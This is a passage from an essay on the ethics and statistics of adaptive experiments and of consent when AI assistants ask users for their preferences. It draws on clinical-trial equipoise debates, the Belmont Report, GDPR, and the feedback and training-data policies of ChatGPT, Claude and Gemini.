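| 1 (burn-in) | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 72% | 62% |
| 2 | 9 of 15 | 16 of 25 | 55% | 53% |
| 3 | 13 of 19 | 13 of 21 | 30% | 40% |
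| 4 | 16 of 24 | 10 of 16 | 17% | – |

B did well in the burn-in, partly by luck, so the rule assigned more people to it. As B's lead shrank, the rule shifted assignments back toward A. By the end, 66% of people who got B had kept their booking, compared with 63% for A. That difference is too small to justify twice the burden, so the developer should adopt A. A rule that counted only kept bookings would have put the chance that B was better at 90% after the burn-in, and would still have favoured B at the end.

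The adaptation did not help the respondents. The total query cost was 242 points, compared with 240 for an equal split. Adaptation helps more when one format is much worse. If only 5 of the first 20 people had kept their booking with A, the damped rule would have given B 94% of the next round, and the minimum share would have reduced this to 80%. Over three such rounds, 24 people would have got the worse format, compared with 60 under an equal split. At the burn-in success rates, this would have lowered the query cost by 144 points. When the developer expects two formats to be similar, equal randomization is simpler and about as good.

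### Which safeguards carry over

The burn-in, damping and minimum share work for questions much as they do for treatments. *Opportunities for Adaptive Experiments to Enable Continuous Improvement in Computer Science Education* (2023) recommends a burn-in for experiments such as those that show or skip prompts asking students to explain their reasoning. The burn-in can also be a length of time, according to *Adaptive Randomization Methods for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2024). For a travel assistant, a full week would include weekday business travellers and people planning holidays at the weekend. With more than two formats, the developer can follow *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) and raise any smaller share to the minimum, then shrink the others until all the shares add up to one.

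Late results, a serious obstacle in many trials, are less of a problem here because people usually answer within seconds or minutes. The limit of one question per person matters more than it does in a trial, because a patient normally enters a trial once but a user may return every day. Without the limit, the most frequent users would get most of the questions and influence the result most. Gosciak, Molitor and Lundberg also use this limit in *Adaptive Randomization in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (2026). They show each participant a single pair of fictitious immigrants and ask which is more worthy of admission. They want to know which of 16 combinations of other characteristics make a college degree matter most and least. An equal split of 800 people would put only 50 on each combination, so they assign more people to the combinations that look most informative. Asking one question per person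 yields less data, but it makes the survey shorter and participants less likely to guess its purpose.

Preferences change, and safeguards against time trends only partly address this. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* suggests assigning some people in every period with fixed probabilities and weighting the results accordingly. This allows a fair comparison of two formats when all success rates are rising, but it doesn't keep old answers up to date. A traveller who hurts a knee may start to prefer an aisle seat, and then last year's answer is wrong. If preferences keep changing, the agent has to ask again from time to time for as long as it runs. Regret that grows in proportion to time is then no longer a sign of a bad rule, because even the best agent would have it.

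The way a question is asked can change the answer. Someone shown two plans with prices may choose the cheaper one, then say that comfort matters most when asked an open question. In a drug trial, researchers measure survival the same way whichever drug a patient gets. Comparing question formats by the answers they produce would be like measuring each drug with a different instrument. The developer needs a result defined the same way for both formats, such as whether the user keeps the booking. Even this measure is imperfect, since a question may lead people to expect a poor booking and therefore keep it.

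Leaving out people who refuse to answer can also make the worse format look better. Suppose the assistant asks 100 people in each format. With A, 90 answer and 63 of them keep their booking, and with B, 70 answer and 56 keep it. B looks better among those who answered, at 80% compared with 70%, but A is better among everyone who was asked, at 63% compared with 56%. Trialists avoid this mistake by counting every patient in the group they were assigned to, and a developer should do the same. It also helps to know who refuses, because if people with medical reasons for their choices avoid the open question, a system that learns from the remaining answers will serve them badly.

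The largest difference from clinical trials is that a question about preferences may have no single best answer. A system that finds that 60% of people prefer the aisle shouldn't seat everyone there. Trials deal with this partly through subgroups, as I-SPY 2 does with tumour types. A developer can do the same and apply the square-root rule to each group separately. If one group has 9,000 users and another has 1,000, with *v* = 0.25 and *c* = 1, the developer should question about 47 people in the larger group and 16 in the smaller. Each member of the smaller group is then three times as likely to be asked. Most methods for choosing feedback aim to improve the model as a whole, according to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which instead studies how to distribute the gains from a shared feedback budget among different kinds of people.

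### Letting participants' preferences affect their assignment

If people differ, an experiment could also take account of what each participant wants. *Incorporating ethics and welfare into randomized experiments* (Narita, 2021) proposes a design that simulates a market. The experimenter's computer gives every participant the same artificial budget and spends it for them on probabilities of getting each treatment, based on how much they say the treatments are worth to them. A treatment is cheaper for people whom it is predicted to help more. The computer adjusts the prices until demand matches the number of places, then ensures that everyone keeps some minimum chance of getting each treatment.

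Suppose 100 people take part in the test of question formats, with 50 places for each format and no predictions about which format would help whom. Sixty prefer A and 40 prefer B. Without a minimum probability for each format, the 60 would each have an 83% chance of getting A, and the 40 would all get B. With a minimum of 20%, those who prefer A have a 70% chance of getting it, and those who prefer B have an 80% chance. On average, 74 people get the format they prefer, compared with 50 under equal randomization.

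Among people with the same stated preference, chance alone decides who gets which format, so the experimenter can compare the formats within each of these groups and then average the results. The experimenter can't just compare everyone who got A with everyone who got B, because most people who got A wanted it.

Narita proves that, judged by participants' preferences and the predicted effects, no other design with the same minimum chances and number of places would be better for some participants without being worse for others. In large experiments, participants also have almost nothing to gain by misreporting what they want. This matters because people who know how their answers will affect their treatment may answer strategically, as *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) points out.

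Narita tested the design by simulation, using data on 1,540 households from an experiment in Kenya that protected springs from contamination. The minimum chance was 20%. The average value households placed on their assignment was 89% higher than in an ordinary randomized trial, and the predicted reduction in child diarrhoea was also larger. Estimates of the treatment's effect were about as precise, with a median *p*-value of 0.04, compared with 0.03 in the ordinary trial. However, Narita estimated the households' preferences from existing data instead of asking the households, so the simulation doesn't include the burden of stating preferences.

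Asking people whether they would rather compare two plans or describe what they want is another query, and it could cancel the benefit by taking as much effort as the question it is meant to improve. The design makes more sense if people can state the preference once, in their settings, and the assistant uses it for many later questions.

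## Whether adaptive allocation treats participants fairly

When an assistant learns from its first users and then asks later users less, the first users do work that mostly benefits other people. Response-adaptive randomization raises a similar problem in medicine. Supporters say it spares participants the worse treatment, while critics say it undermines the condition that makes random assignment acceptable and treats people who join early worse than those who join late.

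### Two meanings of equipoise

A doctor who believes that one treatment is better for a patient normally has a duty to provide it, so assigning treatment by chance needs a justification. In 1974 the legal scholar Charles Fried argued that randomizing is acceptable if the doctor is uncertain which treatment is better, a state ethicists call individual equipoise. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed a broader standard, clinical equipoise, which requires only honest disagreement among informed experts about which treatment is better. Under this standard, every doctor in a trial may have a firm opinion, as long as other experts disagree.

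In *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, the philosopher Alex John London (2018) gives the example of high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant for end-stage breast cancer. Many doctors were convinced it was better than standard chemotherapy, and others thought it would probably do more harm than good. If no doctor was undecided, individual equipoise would have ruled out the trial that could settle the question. Individual equipoise would also end most trials too soon, because a few early results are enough to sway an undecided doctor. And it would permit a trial of treatments that doctors already know are equally good, even though they would learn nothing from it.

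### The case against shifting the odds

Scott Saxman, a clinical researcher, argued in 2015 that an adaptive trial begins in equipoise but loses it as soon as the first results change the odds. From then on, the results favour one treatment, but the trial still assigns some people to the other, even as the evidence against it grows. If treatment A is 70% likely to be better than B, the trial might give A to 70% of new patients, but a doctor who accepted that estimate would give A to all of them. The statistician Richard Royall likewise concluded that a doctor with enough evidence to reduce the next patient's chance of getting B should give that patient A.

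Saxman also objected that adaptive allocation puts more of the risk on early participants. They get even odds because there are no results to adapt to yet, while later participants have a better chance of getting the superior treatment. The two groups don't differ in any way that would justify this.

### London's reply

London reconstructs the dispute as a question of whether an adaptive trial can satisfy five principles at once:

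- **Social value:** a study must have a reasonable prospect of producing information that improves treatment.
- **Concern for welfare:** researchers may not knowingly give someone a treatment that they know, or credibly believe, is worse than another available one.
- **No impermissible gambles:** if it would be wrong to give someone a treatment outright, it is also wrong to give them a chance of getting it by lot.
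- **Equal regard:** researchers may not show less concern for some participants in order to advance science or help others.
- **Rational expectation:** it is rational to prefer a trial that offers a better chance of getting the treatment that turns out to be superior.

According to the critics, an adaptive trial satisfies rational expectation only by violating concern for welfare, equal regard and the ban on impermissible gambles. London replies that they mistake the odds for a single doctor's beliefs. He compares the trial to a health system in which some experts recommend A and others recommend B. A patient who sees one of them at random might get either treatment, and both would be acceptable care. If an expert may give this patient B, a trial may give the patient a 30% chance of B. As results favour A, some of B's supporters change their minds quickly and others wait for more evidence.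 The trial's odds represent the share of experts who favour each treatment at that point, and B remains permissible as long as some responsible experts would still recommend it.

One might object that we could average the experts' opinions and give every patient the treatment the average favours. London answers that the average can give absurd results. To put numbers on London's example, suppose one expert is 90% sure that A is better and 90% sure that it is hot in Beijing today, while another gives each a 10% chance. Both think the weather has nothing to do with the treatment. Averaging their opinions gives each claim a 50% chance, but gives a 41% chance that both are true (the average of 81% and 1%). Learning that it is hot in Beijing would therefore raise the averaged chance that A is better from 50% to 82%, although it would not change either expert's mind about the treatment.

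London's argument shows that unequal odds are not wrong in themselves, but Colin Begg, a biostatistician, recently called response-adaptive randomization "explicitly unethical". Baas, Pin and colleagues, including London, reply in *Rejoinder* (2026) with the example of a treatment that 40% of experts recommend. If equipoise required an even split of opinion, no trial could assign anyone to this treatment, even though those experts may give it to their own patients.

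Real trials may not resemble London's imagined health system, because their odds usually come from a formula. In the earlier example of Thompson sampling, the results of eight patients gave the ninth a 90% chance of getting treatment A. Few would expect nine in ten experts to recommend A on so little evidence. The trial would still be permissible by London's standard, but its odds would not represent expert opinion. London says designers should build in the views of sceptics as well as enthusiasts, and decide explicitly when a shrinking group no longer counts as responsible. How to draw that line is an unsolved problem for any version of equipoise.

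### Early and late participants

London's reply shows that everyone in the trial gets a treatment that some experts recommend. This only partly answers Saxman's complaint about timing, which concerns how participants fare compared with each other. Two people with the same illness can both get acceptable care and still have different odds because one joined in March and the other in October.

Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, considers several defences of the procedure. One is that it is fair because it applies the same rule to everyone, using the evidence available when they join. Sim thinks the resulting differences still need their own justification. Another is that people can choose when to enrol, but somebody has to go first, and the sickest patients often can't wait. The statistician Christopher Palmer argued that treating tomorrow's patients better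 than today's is what medical progress means. Sim replies that investigators choose how a trial distributes its benefits over time, whereas nobody chooses when patients fall ill.

The complaint that adaptive allocation is unfair to early participants looks weaker when we compare their chances with those under equal randomization. Suppose treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 30%. With adaptive allocation, early participants have an even chance of getting either treatment, so their chance of success is 40%. Late participants have an 80% chance of getting A, so theirs is 46%. Under equal randomization, everyone would have a 40% chance. In a trial of the same size, adaptation therefore doesn't lower early participants' chances, and abandoning it would remove the inequality only by making late participants worse off. Abandoning it would also move the inequality to the end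 of the trial, since the last participant would have an even chance of getting A and the next patient treated afterwards could be given A with certainty.

Limiting the adaptation has a similar effect. If no one could have more than a 60% chance of getting A, late participants' chance of success would fall to 42%, and early participants would gain nothing. But Sim notes that such limits make the trial less likely to favour the wrong treatment.

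### Whether participants really benefit

Supporters often say that adaptive trials put the individual participant's welfare first. Sim disagrees, because changing the odds of getting each treatment improves results on average, but some people still get the one that the evidence disfavours. Supporters also need a principled line between evidence that justifies giving fewer people a treatment and evidence that requires giving it to nobody. They could base that line on the value of information, so that researchers keep using the disfavoured treatment as long as the benefit of what they learn exceeds the expected loss to the people who get it. But this weighs some people's losses against other people's gains, so it supports Sim's view that the justification is collective.

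Hey and Kimmelman (2015) conclude in *Are Outcome-Adaptive Allocation Trials Ethical?* that adaptive allocation has no ethical advantage in trials with two treatments. In their view, equal allocation is the most efficient scheme, so an adaptive trial must expose more people to the burdens of research to reach an equally reliable conclusion. They find adaptive allocation less contentious in trials with several treatments.

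Sim adds that because the trial is larger, more people may get the worse treatment even if they are a smaller share of participants. This need not happen. With the success rates above, a trial with 146 people on A and 73 on B estimates the difference as precisely as one with 100 on each. The first trial needs 19 more people but gives the worse treatment to 27 fewer. The number who get the worse treatment is more likely to rise if the trial favours the wrong treatment for part of its course. In a commentary on Hey and Kimmelman, Marc Buyse warned that this can happen.

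In another commentary, Berry replied that an uneven split, such as four to one, can be more efficient when a trial studies safety as well as effectiveness. Sim points out that a fixed four-to-one split would have the same advantage. Sim also cites *Commentary on Hey and Kimmelman* (Joffe and Ellenberg, 2015) for the concern that people who discover they are on the disfavoured treatment may drop out, making the groups harder to compare.

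In *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics*, Hey (2019) argues that researchers should not advertise adaptation as a benefit to participants. As long as experts disagree about which treatment is better, Hey says, there is no reason to think that anyone gains or loses from their assignment. This seems too strong, because a patient could reasonably prefer a treatment that is 70% likely to be better even while experts disagree about it. Still, researchers could easily oversell a modest improvement in someone's odds.

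Kimmelman and London, who were among the disputants, have since found common ground. Both contributed to *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026), which argues that researchers should justify whichever design they choose by the value of the information, the burden on participants and the use of scarce resources. The paper points out that a trial that fails to answer its question imposes burdens for nothing. A developer who asks people for their preferences and never uses the answers does the same.

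### What participants understand

Many participants believe that a trial will choose the treatment that is best for them, a mistake known as the therapeutic misconception. Researchers first described it about 40 years ago in a trial of a psychiatric drug. Participants could explain randomization in theory, but when one was asked how the trial would assign their own treatment, they said "I hope it isn't by chance" (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2023, *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*).

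Berry cites an argument by Meurer and colleagues that adaptive trials partly remedy participants' mistaken belief that a trial is meant to help them. If the belief persists, they argue, researchers should make helping participants one of the trial's goals. Sim replies that the misconception is about individual care, whereas an adaptive trial changes the odds of getting each treatment according to average results, not a particular patient's needs. Telling people that assignment follows the evidence may even strengthen their belief that someone has chosen a treatment for them. Those who get the favoured treatment may also mistake its provisional lead for proof that it is better.

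Proper consent is also harder to obtain. Participants would have to understand that their odds of getting each treatment will change, that they may still get the one that is behind, and that the one that is ahead may turn out to be worse. Sim thinks researchers should also give new information to people already in the trial. But telling everyone which treatment is ahead could influence how participants respond and how investigators judge the results.

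Even ordinary randomization confuses many people. *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research* reports two experiments in which people read a consent form and answered questions about the trial. In the first, with 658 people, 22–23% thought a doctor would choose each patient's treatment. In the second, 33–48% thought so, depending on the form, and a version with modified key information did best. In the first experiment, 94% of those who misunderstood both the method of assignment and the purpose of the study were willing to enrol a family member, compared with 65% of those who understood both. A high enrolment rate is therefore poor evidence of informed consent, although this result doesn't prove that confusion makes people willing to enrol others.

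Participants may find a simple comparison unacceptable even when they report understanding it well. In *Trial participants' self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets*, Shiely, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found this for some descriptions of randomization, especially those that refer to gambling or luck.

There is much less evidence about adaptive trials. Heynemann and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no one had examined how participants understand Bayesian adaptive randomization. The 2026 review *Understanding how the informed consent process influences the decision to participate* found few empirical studies of consent in adaptive platform trials, which can add and drop treatments as they run. It also found that descriptions of adaptive randomization and the likelihood of benefit can affect how people see enrolment. Sim's claim that adaptation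 strengthens the misconception is therefore plausible but largely untested.

Users of AI systems could make a similar mistake. Someone who chooses between two replies may think they are improving their own assistant, when most of the benefit goes to other people. Users are more likely to believe this if the company says its system "adapts to your answers".

### What this means for questions

Clinical equipoise can justify testing two question formats when informed people disagree about which is better. It can't justify asking a question whose answer will only help others, because nobody thinks that answering is better for the respondent than being left alone. Such a question is more like an extra blood test that a trial requires for research. Asking it is justified because the burden is small and the information is useful to other people, and the respondent should be free to refuse.

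Saxman's objection to using a disfavoured option is weak for most questions. In the earlier test of two formats, the open question looked about 1 point per person better after the first round. Someone who still got the other format lost very little, and the developer could have switched everyone to the better format the same day. A patient, by contrast, may be unable to switch treatments, and a failed one may do permanent harm.

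But the inequality between early and late participants can be greater than in a trial. Everyone in a trial contributes a result, whereas an AI system may ask 50 early users a question and never ask anyone else. London's reply doesn't help here, because it depends on there being experts who would recommend each option for the person's own good.

To compare possible remedies, suppose an assistant serves 10,000 users, who arrive in ten groups of 1,000. As in the earlier calculation of how many people to ask, each question has a query cost of 1 point, and each user has an expected loss of 0.25/*m* points once the assistant has *m* answers. The assistant collects a group's answers before it serves that group. The table shows each group's total burden, which is its query cost plus its loss from imperfect guesses.

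| Arrangement | First group | Second group | Last group | All ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask 50 people in the first group | 55 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Ask 50 people in every group | 55 | 53 | 51 | 515 |
| Ask 5 people in every group | 55 | 30 | 10 | 196 |
| Ask 14 in the first group and 4 in each later one | 32 | 18 | 9 | 141 |
| Ask 50 in the first group and share the cost of compensating them | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

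Asking 50 people in every group makes the burdens nearly equal, but only by asking later users questions that hardly improve anything and do nothing for the first group.

Spreading 50 questions evenly over time doesn't help the first group either. Its members answer only five questions instead of 50, but the assistant has so little information that they lose another 50 points through its poor guesses. Asking somewhat more people at the start helps the first group, though later groups are worse off than if the first group had answered everything. Spreading questions out makes more sense if preferences change, because the developer needs new answers anyway.

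Compensation does best in this example. It keeps the total burden at 100 and leaves no group worse off than if the developer had asked five people in each. The calculation assumes that payment fully makes up for the effort, doesn't make people answer carelessly, and reaches the 50 people who answered rather than early users in general. The developer could pay them from the revenue that a better assistant brings in. Early access to the product is a weaker form of compensation because users who were never asked anything get it too.

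Timing also matters when the answers help only the person who gives them, because someone who leaves early may not benefit enough to make up for the effort of answering. Suppose an assistant asks a new user six questions, each a burden of 1 point, and the answers improve every later booking by 2 points. Someone who books ten trips gains 14 points overall, but someone who stops after two loses 2. If the two most useful questions provide 1.2 of the 2 points, the assistant could ask those first and leave the rest for later trips. A user who answered only those two and left after two trips would then gain 0.4 points.

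A payment scheme for a ten-second question about seats could be more trouble than the question itself. The case for compensation and restraint is stronger if the early questions concern illness, money or a death in the family. Fifty people would then give up some of their privacy so that thousands of others could keep theirs, and the developer could not later restore what the fifty had lost.

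## Consent from users who are asked for their preferences

Compensating people for their effort doesn't show that they agreed to make it. The usual standard for consent is the Belmont Report, which a US national commission wrote in 1979. It cites abuses such as the Tuskegee study, whose researchers withheld effective treatment from Black men with syphilis. The commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, and said researchers should tell participants that they can withdraw at any time. The US Department of Health and Human Services publishes the full text as *Read the Belmont Report*.

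The commission wrote about biomedical and behavioural research and left social experiments to a later body, so applying its principles to a travel assistant takes some interpretation. It distinguished practice, which aims only to help a particular patient or client, from research, which aims at general knowledge. Asking a user "Aisle or window?" is like practice when the assistant needs the answer to book that user's seat, and more like research when the developer wants it to predict what many other people will prefer.

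### The elements of consent

People who volunteer for research take on a burden they don't need to. The commission therefore thought they might want more information than a patient does, enough to decide whether to help produce knowledge. When a system asks which seat a user prefers, one sentence could be enough: "We'll use your answer for this booking and, if you agree, to train our model for other people."

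Full disclosure can spoil a test. If users knew which of two replies came from a new model, they might favour it. Under the Belmont standard, the developer could withhold that detail only if the test would not work otherwise, any undisclosed risks were no more than minimal, and there was a suitable plan for telling users afterwards. The developer could not withhold it just because disclosure was inconvenient.

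Few users will have understood a disclosure deep in the terms of service. The Belmont Report made researchers responsible for checking that participants understand what they are told, with a stronger duty when the risks are greater. An assistant doesn't need to check a user's understanding before asking which seat they prefer. If it asks about an illness, though, users should know before they type whether a human reviewer might read the answer. They should also know who benefits from their answers, to avoid something like the therapeutic misconception, in which research participants wrongly assume that a study is designed to treat them.

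Consent is voluntary only if it is free of threats, excessive rewards and pressure from people in authority. The commission's examples include threatening to withdraw health services to which someone is entitled. An assistant can insist on a date before booking a flight because it can't book without one, but hiding the flights until the user rates an earlier reply would be improper pressure.

Users can easily withdraw consent before their answer is used in training, because the developer can delete it. Deleting it afterward doesn't undo the training. A developer could keep new answers out of training for a set period, such as 30 days, to give people time to change their minds.

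### Answering, remembering and training

Suppose a passenger needs an aisle seat because of a bowel condition. They may be willing to tell an AI assistant about the condition for this booking, but not want it to remember, and they may object strongly to a company training a model on what they said. Using the answer for the booking benefits the passenger and ends with the flight. Remembering it saves them from answering again, but the record could leak or go out of date. Training mostly benefits other people and is hard to reverse. Agreeing to one of these uses doesn't imply agreeing to the others. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes separate settings for memory and training.

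The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also distinguishes between purposes by requiring a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. Consent is one option. It has to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. A pre-ticked box doesn't count, and withdrawing consent has to be as easy as giving it. For data about health, religion and some other sensitive subjects, a company generally needs explicit consent or a special exemption. For other data, it can instead rely on a "legitimate interest" that people's rights don't outweigh. People can then object, and the company has to stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

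According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the legal basis for its assistant in the EU and the UK depends on how data is used. Google relies on its contract with the user to answer requests, on consent for the Memory feature, and on legitimate interests to improve its models with people's chats. Google therefore needs consent to remember things for the user's own benefit, but not to use the same chats to benefit others. The Belmont principles suggest that consent matters more for training, because that use most resembles research.

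### The cost of asking permission

A request for consent is also a question, and "May I ask about your seat?" interrupts the user about as much as "Aisle or window?" does. A developer who tried to get perfect consent could easily use up more of people's attention than the preference questions would.

To compare the alternatives, suppose an assistant has 100 optional questions for a user over a year. Ten are about subjects the user would rather keep private, and answering each of these is a burden of 6 points. Each request for permission is a burden of 0.5 points. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

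| Form of consent | Burden of the consent process | Harm from unwanted questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for every question, and the user reads each request | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Permission for every question, but the user agrees to half the private ones out of habit | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| One broad consent at the start | 2 | 60 | 62 |
| Standing setting, with two private questions slipping through | 4 | 12 | 16 |
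| Notice with opt-out, which one user in ten uses | 1 | 54 | 55 |

Asking permission every time gives the most protection, but only if people keep reading the requests. Asking once for broad consent takes little effort, but nobody knows at that point what the assistant will ask, so someone who agreed to questions about travel may not have expected one about a pregnancy. A notice with an opt-out mostly protects people who read notices, and those who opt out also lose any benefit from the questions they wouldn't have minded.

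A standing setting lets users choose how often the assistant may ask and about which subjects. It does best in this comparison because one decision covers many questions, but people have to find the setting and predict what will bother them. If an assistant asks only five questions a year, requesting permission each time totals 2.5 points, less than the setting's 4.

Research on consent requests suggests that agreeing out of habit is a problem. For *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed different versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more likely people were to accept. Polite wording and buttons that emphasised the choice made people less likely to accept. Böhme and Köpsell think people had got used to dialogs they had to accept before they could continue.

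The layout of a consent notice also affects how many people agree. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 40 people in which removing the "reject" button from the first page of a cookie notice raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Neither study involved an AI assistant, and the second was small. Still, if removing a button from the first page changes consent that much, a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of what people want.

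For an ordinary question, the developer can avoid a separate request for consent by adding a "Skip" button. Users can then choose whether to answer, so answering can count as consent to answer. The developer needs separate agreement to remember the answer or use it for training, which users can give through a standing setting. For private subjects, it makes sense to ask for consent at the time, because people can't foresee every such question when they choose their settings.

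### How companies treat ratings and chats

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, comes fairly close to this. It sometimes asks "How is Claude doing this session?" and records only the rating. It may then ask separately whether Anthropic can look at the transcript, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Don't ask again". According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company keeps shared transcripts for up to six months and can't use them to train its models. Users can turn the survey off or set the probability that it appears.

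In ordinary chat products, one tap on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button can send the company the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training.

| Product | When ordinary chats can be used for training | What a rating can add after the user opts out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Free, Plus and Pro) | Unless the user turns training off | The entire conversation |
| Claude (Free, Pro and Max) | Unless the user opts out | The entire conversation |
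| Gemini | While the "Keep activity" setting is on | The last 24 hours of chats, with uploads and data from connected apps |

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* contains the exception for ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contains the one for Claude. Anthropic states that users have no obligation to give feedback. According to its *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic keeps rated conversations for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using them. It excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied it into the chat. Google keeps feedback and the related chats for up to three years, and specially trained staff review them.

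Suppose someone has turned training off, spends the morning asking Gemini about a cancer diagnosis, and in the afternoon gives a hotel suggestion a thumbs-down. The morning's chats can go to Google with the rating. Google discloses this in its privacy notice, but the user is unlikely to think of it when tapping the button. Letting the user choose whether to send the chats with the rating would be closer to informed consent.

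Side-by-side comparisons can collect just as much data. In Google AI Studio, a tool for developers, choosing between two replies sends Google the conversation history, uploaded files, both replies and the model's settings, according to Google's *Feedback*. Google describes the vote as voluntary and advises against giving feedback on conversations that contain personal or confidential information. OpenAI's examples of feedback are thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is unclear whether picking one of two ChatGPT replies has the same effect as those ratings.

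Defaults can also change after people have joined. Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users had turned the setting on. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records the switch to training on chats unless users turn the setting off. Existing users had to choose a setting to continue using Claude, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*. Anthropic therefore at least asked them explicitly instead of changing the default quietly. If users allow training, Anthropic also keeps their chats for five years instead of 30 days.

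Business customers get stronger protection. OpenAI doesn't train on their data unless they opt in, and Anthropic has a similar policy for commercial accounts. Companies can run these products without training on every customer's chats by default, though they might improve their models more slowly if consumers had the same terms.

### Asking only some of the participants

In 1979 Marvin Zelen proposed a way for medical researchers to seek consent from fewer people. They assign patients at random, then ask only those assigned to the new treatment. These patients know what they will get if they agree, and they get standard care if they decline. The other patients get the standard care they would have had anyway, so they aren't asked and may never learn that there was a trial.

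Doctors find this easier than explaining that chance will decide the treatment, and patients don't have to agree to an uncertain outcome. But the patients on standard care are in a study without knowing it, and some might have wanted the new treatment. A doctor who already knows a patient's assignment may also describe the options less neutrally. The statistician Christopher Palmer wrote in 2002 that in the few trials that used the design, participants and others had considered it deceptive and manipulative, at least for serious conditions.

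Zelen's design also needs more patients when some decline the new treatment. Suppose the new treatment works for 50% of patients and standard care for 30%, and a fifth of the patients assigned to the new treatment choose standard care instead. Researchers still have to count them in the group they were assigned to, so that group's success rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%. The difference between the groups shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16, and the trial needs about (20/16)² ≈ 1.56 times as many patients to detect it.

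A developer could use the same shortcut to test a new question on 500 of its 10,000 users. It would ask only those 500 for permission, sparing the other 9,500 a request, and compare the two groups' bookings. The case for this is stronger than in medicine because nobody in the comparison group misses a treatment that might have saved them, but the developer still uses their records. For seat bookings, a notice and a working opt-out are probably enough, but for questions about debt or illness, people should have the chance to refuse first.

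### The Facebook experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. Some saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by about 0.04.

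These effects were tiny, but their publication caused an outcry. Kramer and colleagues argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened an account. This consent was extremely broad, since users were not told about the experiment and could not leave it. The journal later published an expression of concern about informed consent and the lack of an opt-out. It also noted that US federal rules on human research did not bind Facebook, a private company.

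Facebook was already filtering its users' feeds before the experiment, and they hadn't agreed to each version of the filter either. If the company had switched everyone to a feed with fewer positive posts, more people would have been affected and nobody would have measured the harm. This makes it hard to explain why a test should need more consent than an untested change for everyone.

### Whether people object to experiments

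MindBlog's *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections* (2019) reports on 16 studies by Michelle Meyer and colleagues, with 5,873 participants. Participants often approved of giving everyone policy A or giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of an experiment comparing the two. In one scenario, the policies were two drugs, and people had no reason to think either was better. Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019) describes a version without explicit randomization, in which patients got the drug that the available doctor happened to prescribe. People still rated this as less appropriate than giving everyone the same drug, but the difference was smaller.

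Many participants complained that nobody had asked for consent to the experiment. According to the science magazine Nautilus, fewer than 1% raised consent when the leader imposed an untested policy on everyone, although in both cases people got an untested policy without agreeing to it. Meyer and colleagues suggest one explanation, that people overestimate what experts know. An experiment reveals that a doctor or manager doesn't know which option is better, and people may find that unsettling.

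Other researchers doubted that people dislike experiments as such. In *Critical condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn report six studies in which people found a company's experiment at least as acceptable as the worst policy it contained. They also criticised how Meyer and colleagues had compared the ratings. Suppose half of the participants rate policy A at 5 and policy B at 1, and the other half do the reverse. Both policies then average 3. If everyone rates the experiment as low as the policy they like least, it averages 1 and looks unpopular, even though nobody rates it below that policy. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) report that correcting this problem removed the effect in the seven scenarios they tested.

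Meyer and colleagues then had each participant rate both policies and the experiment, and found that people often disapproved of the experiment while approving of both policies. According to Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, a later exact repeat of one of the original studies found the same aversion, but six studies with altered scenarios did not find it in general. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the altered studies changed several things at once, such as the number of hospitals people judged and the number of ratings they gave. The aversion therefore seems real in some scenarios, but we don't know how common it is.

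Whichever side is right, these studies measure people's reactions, which don't determine when consent is necessary. A developer shouldn't conclude from them that giving everyone an untested default is more respectful than testing it on half of them, or that tests need no consent. People could reasonably want more say over both the defaults and the tests.

Platforms seldom ask users for consent before including them in a test. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media users rarely know they are in one. It recommends that researchers studying sensitive subjects use a website they control, where they can obtain consent or explain the study afterwards. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads* used Meta's advertising system to test messages encouraging COVID-19 vaccination. The researchers didn't seek consent, and their university's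 review board approved this because they would see only aggregate results. Aggregate results protect users' privacy from the researchers, but users still have no say in whether they take part.

### When people refuse

Refusing to answer a question often makes the service somewhat worse. If a user won't say which seat they prefer, the assistant has to guess. This loss is unavoidable, and the user can take it into account when deciding whether to answer. But if the service also withholds something that doesn't depend on the answer, that loss is avoidable.

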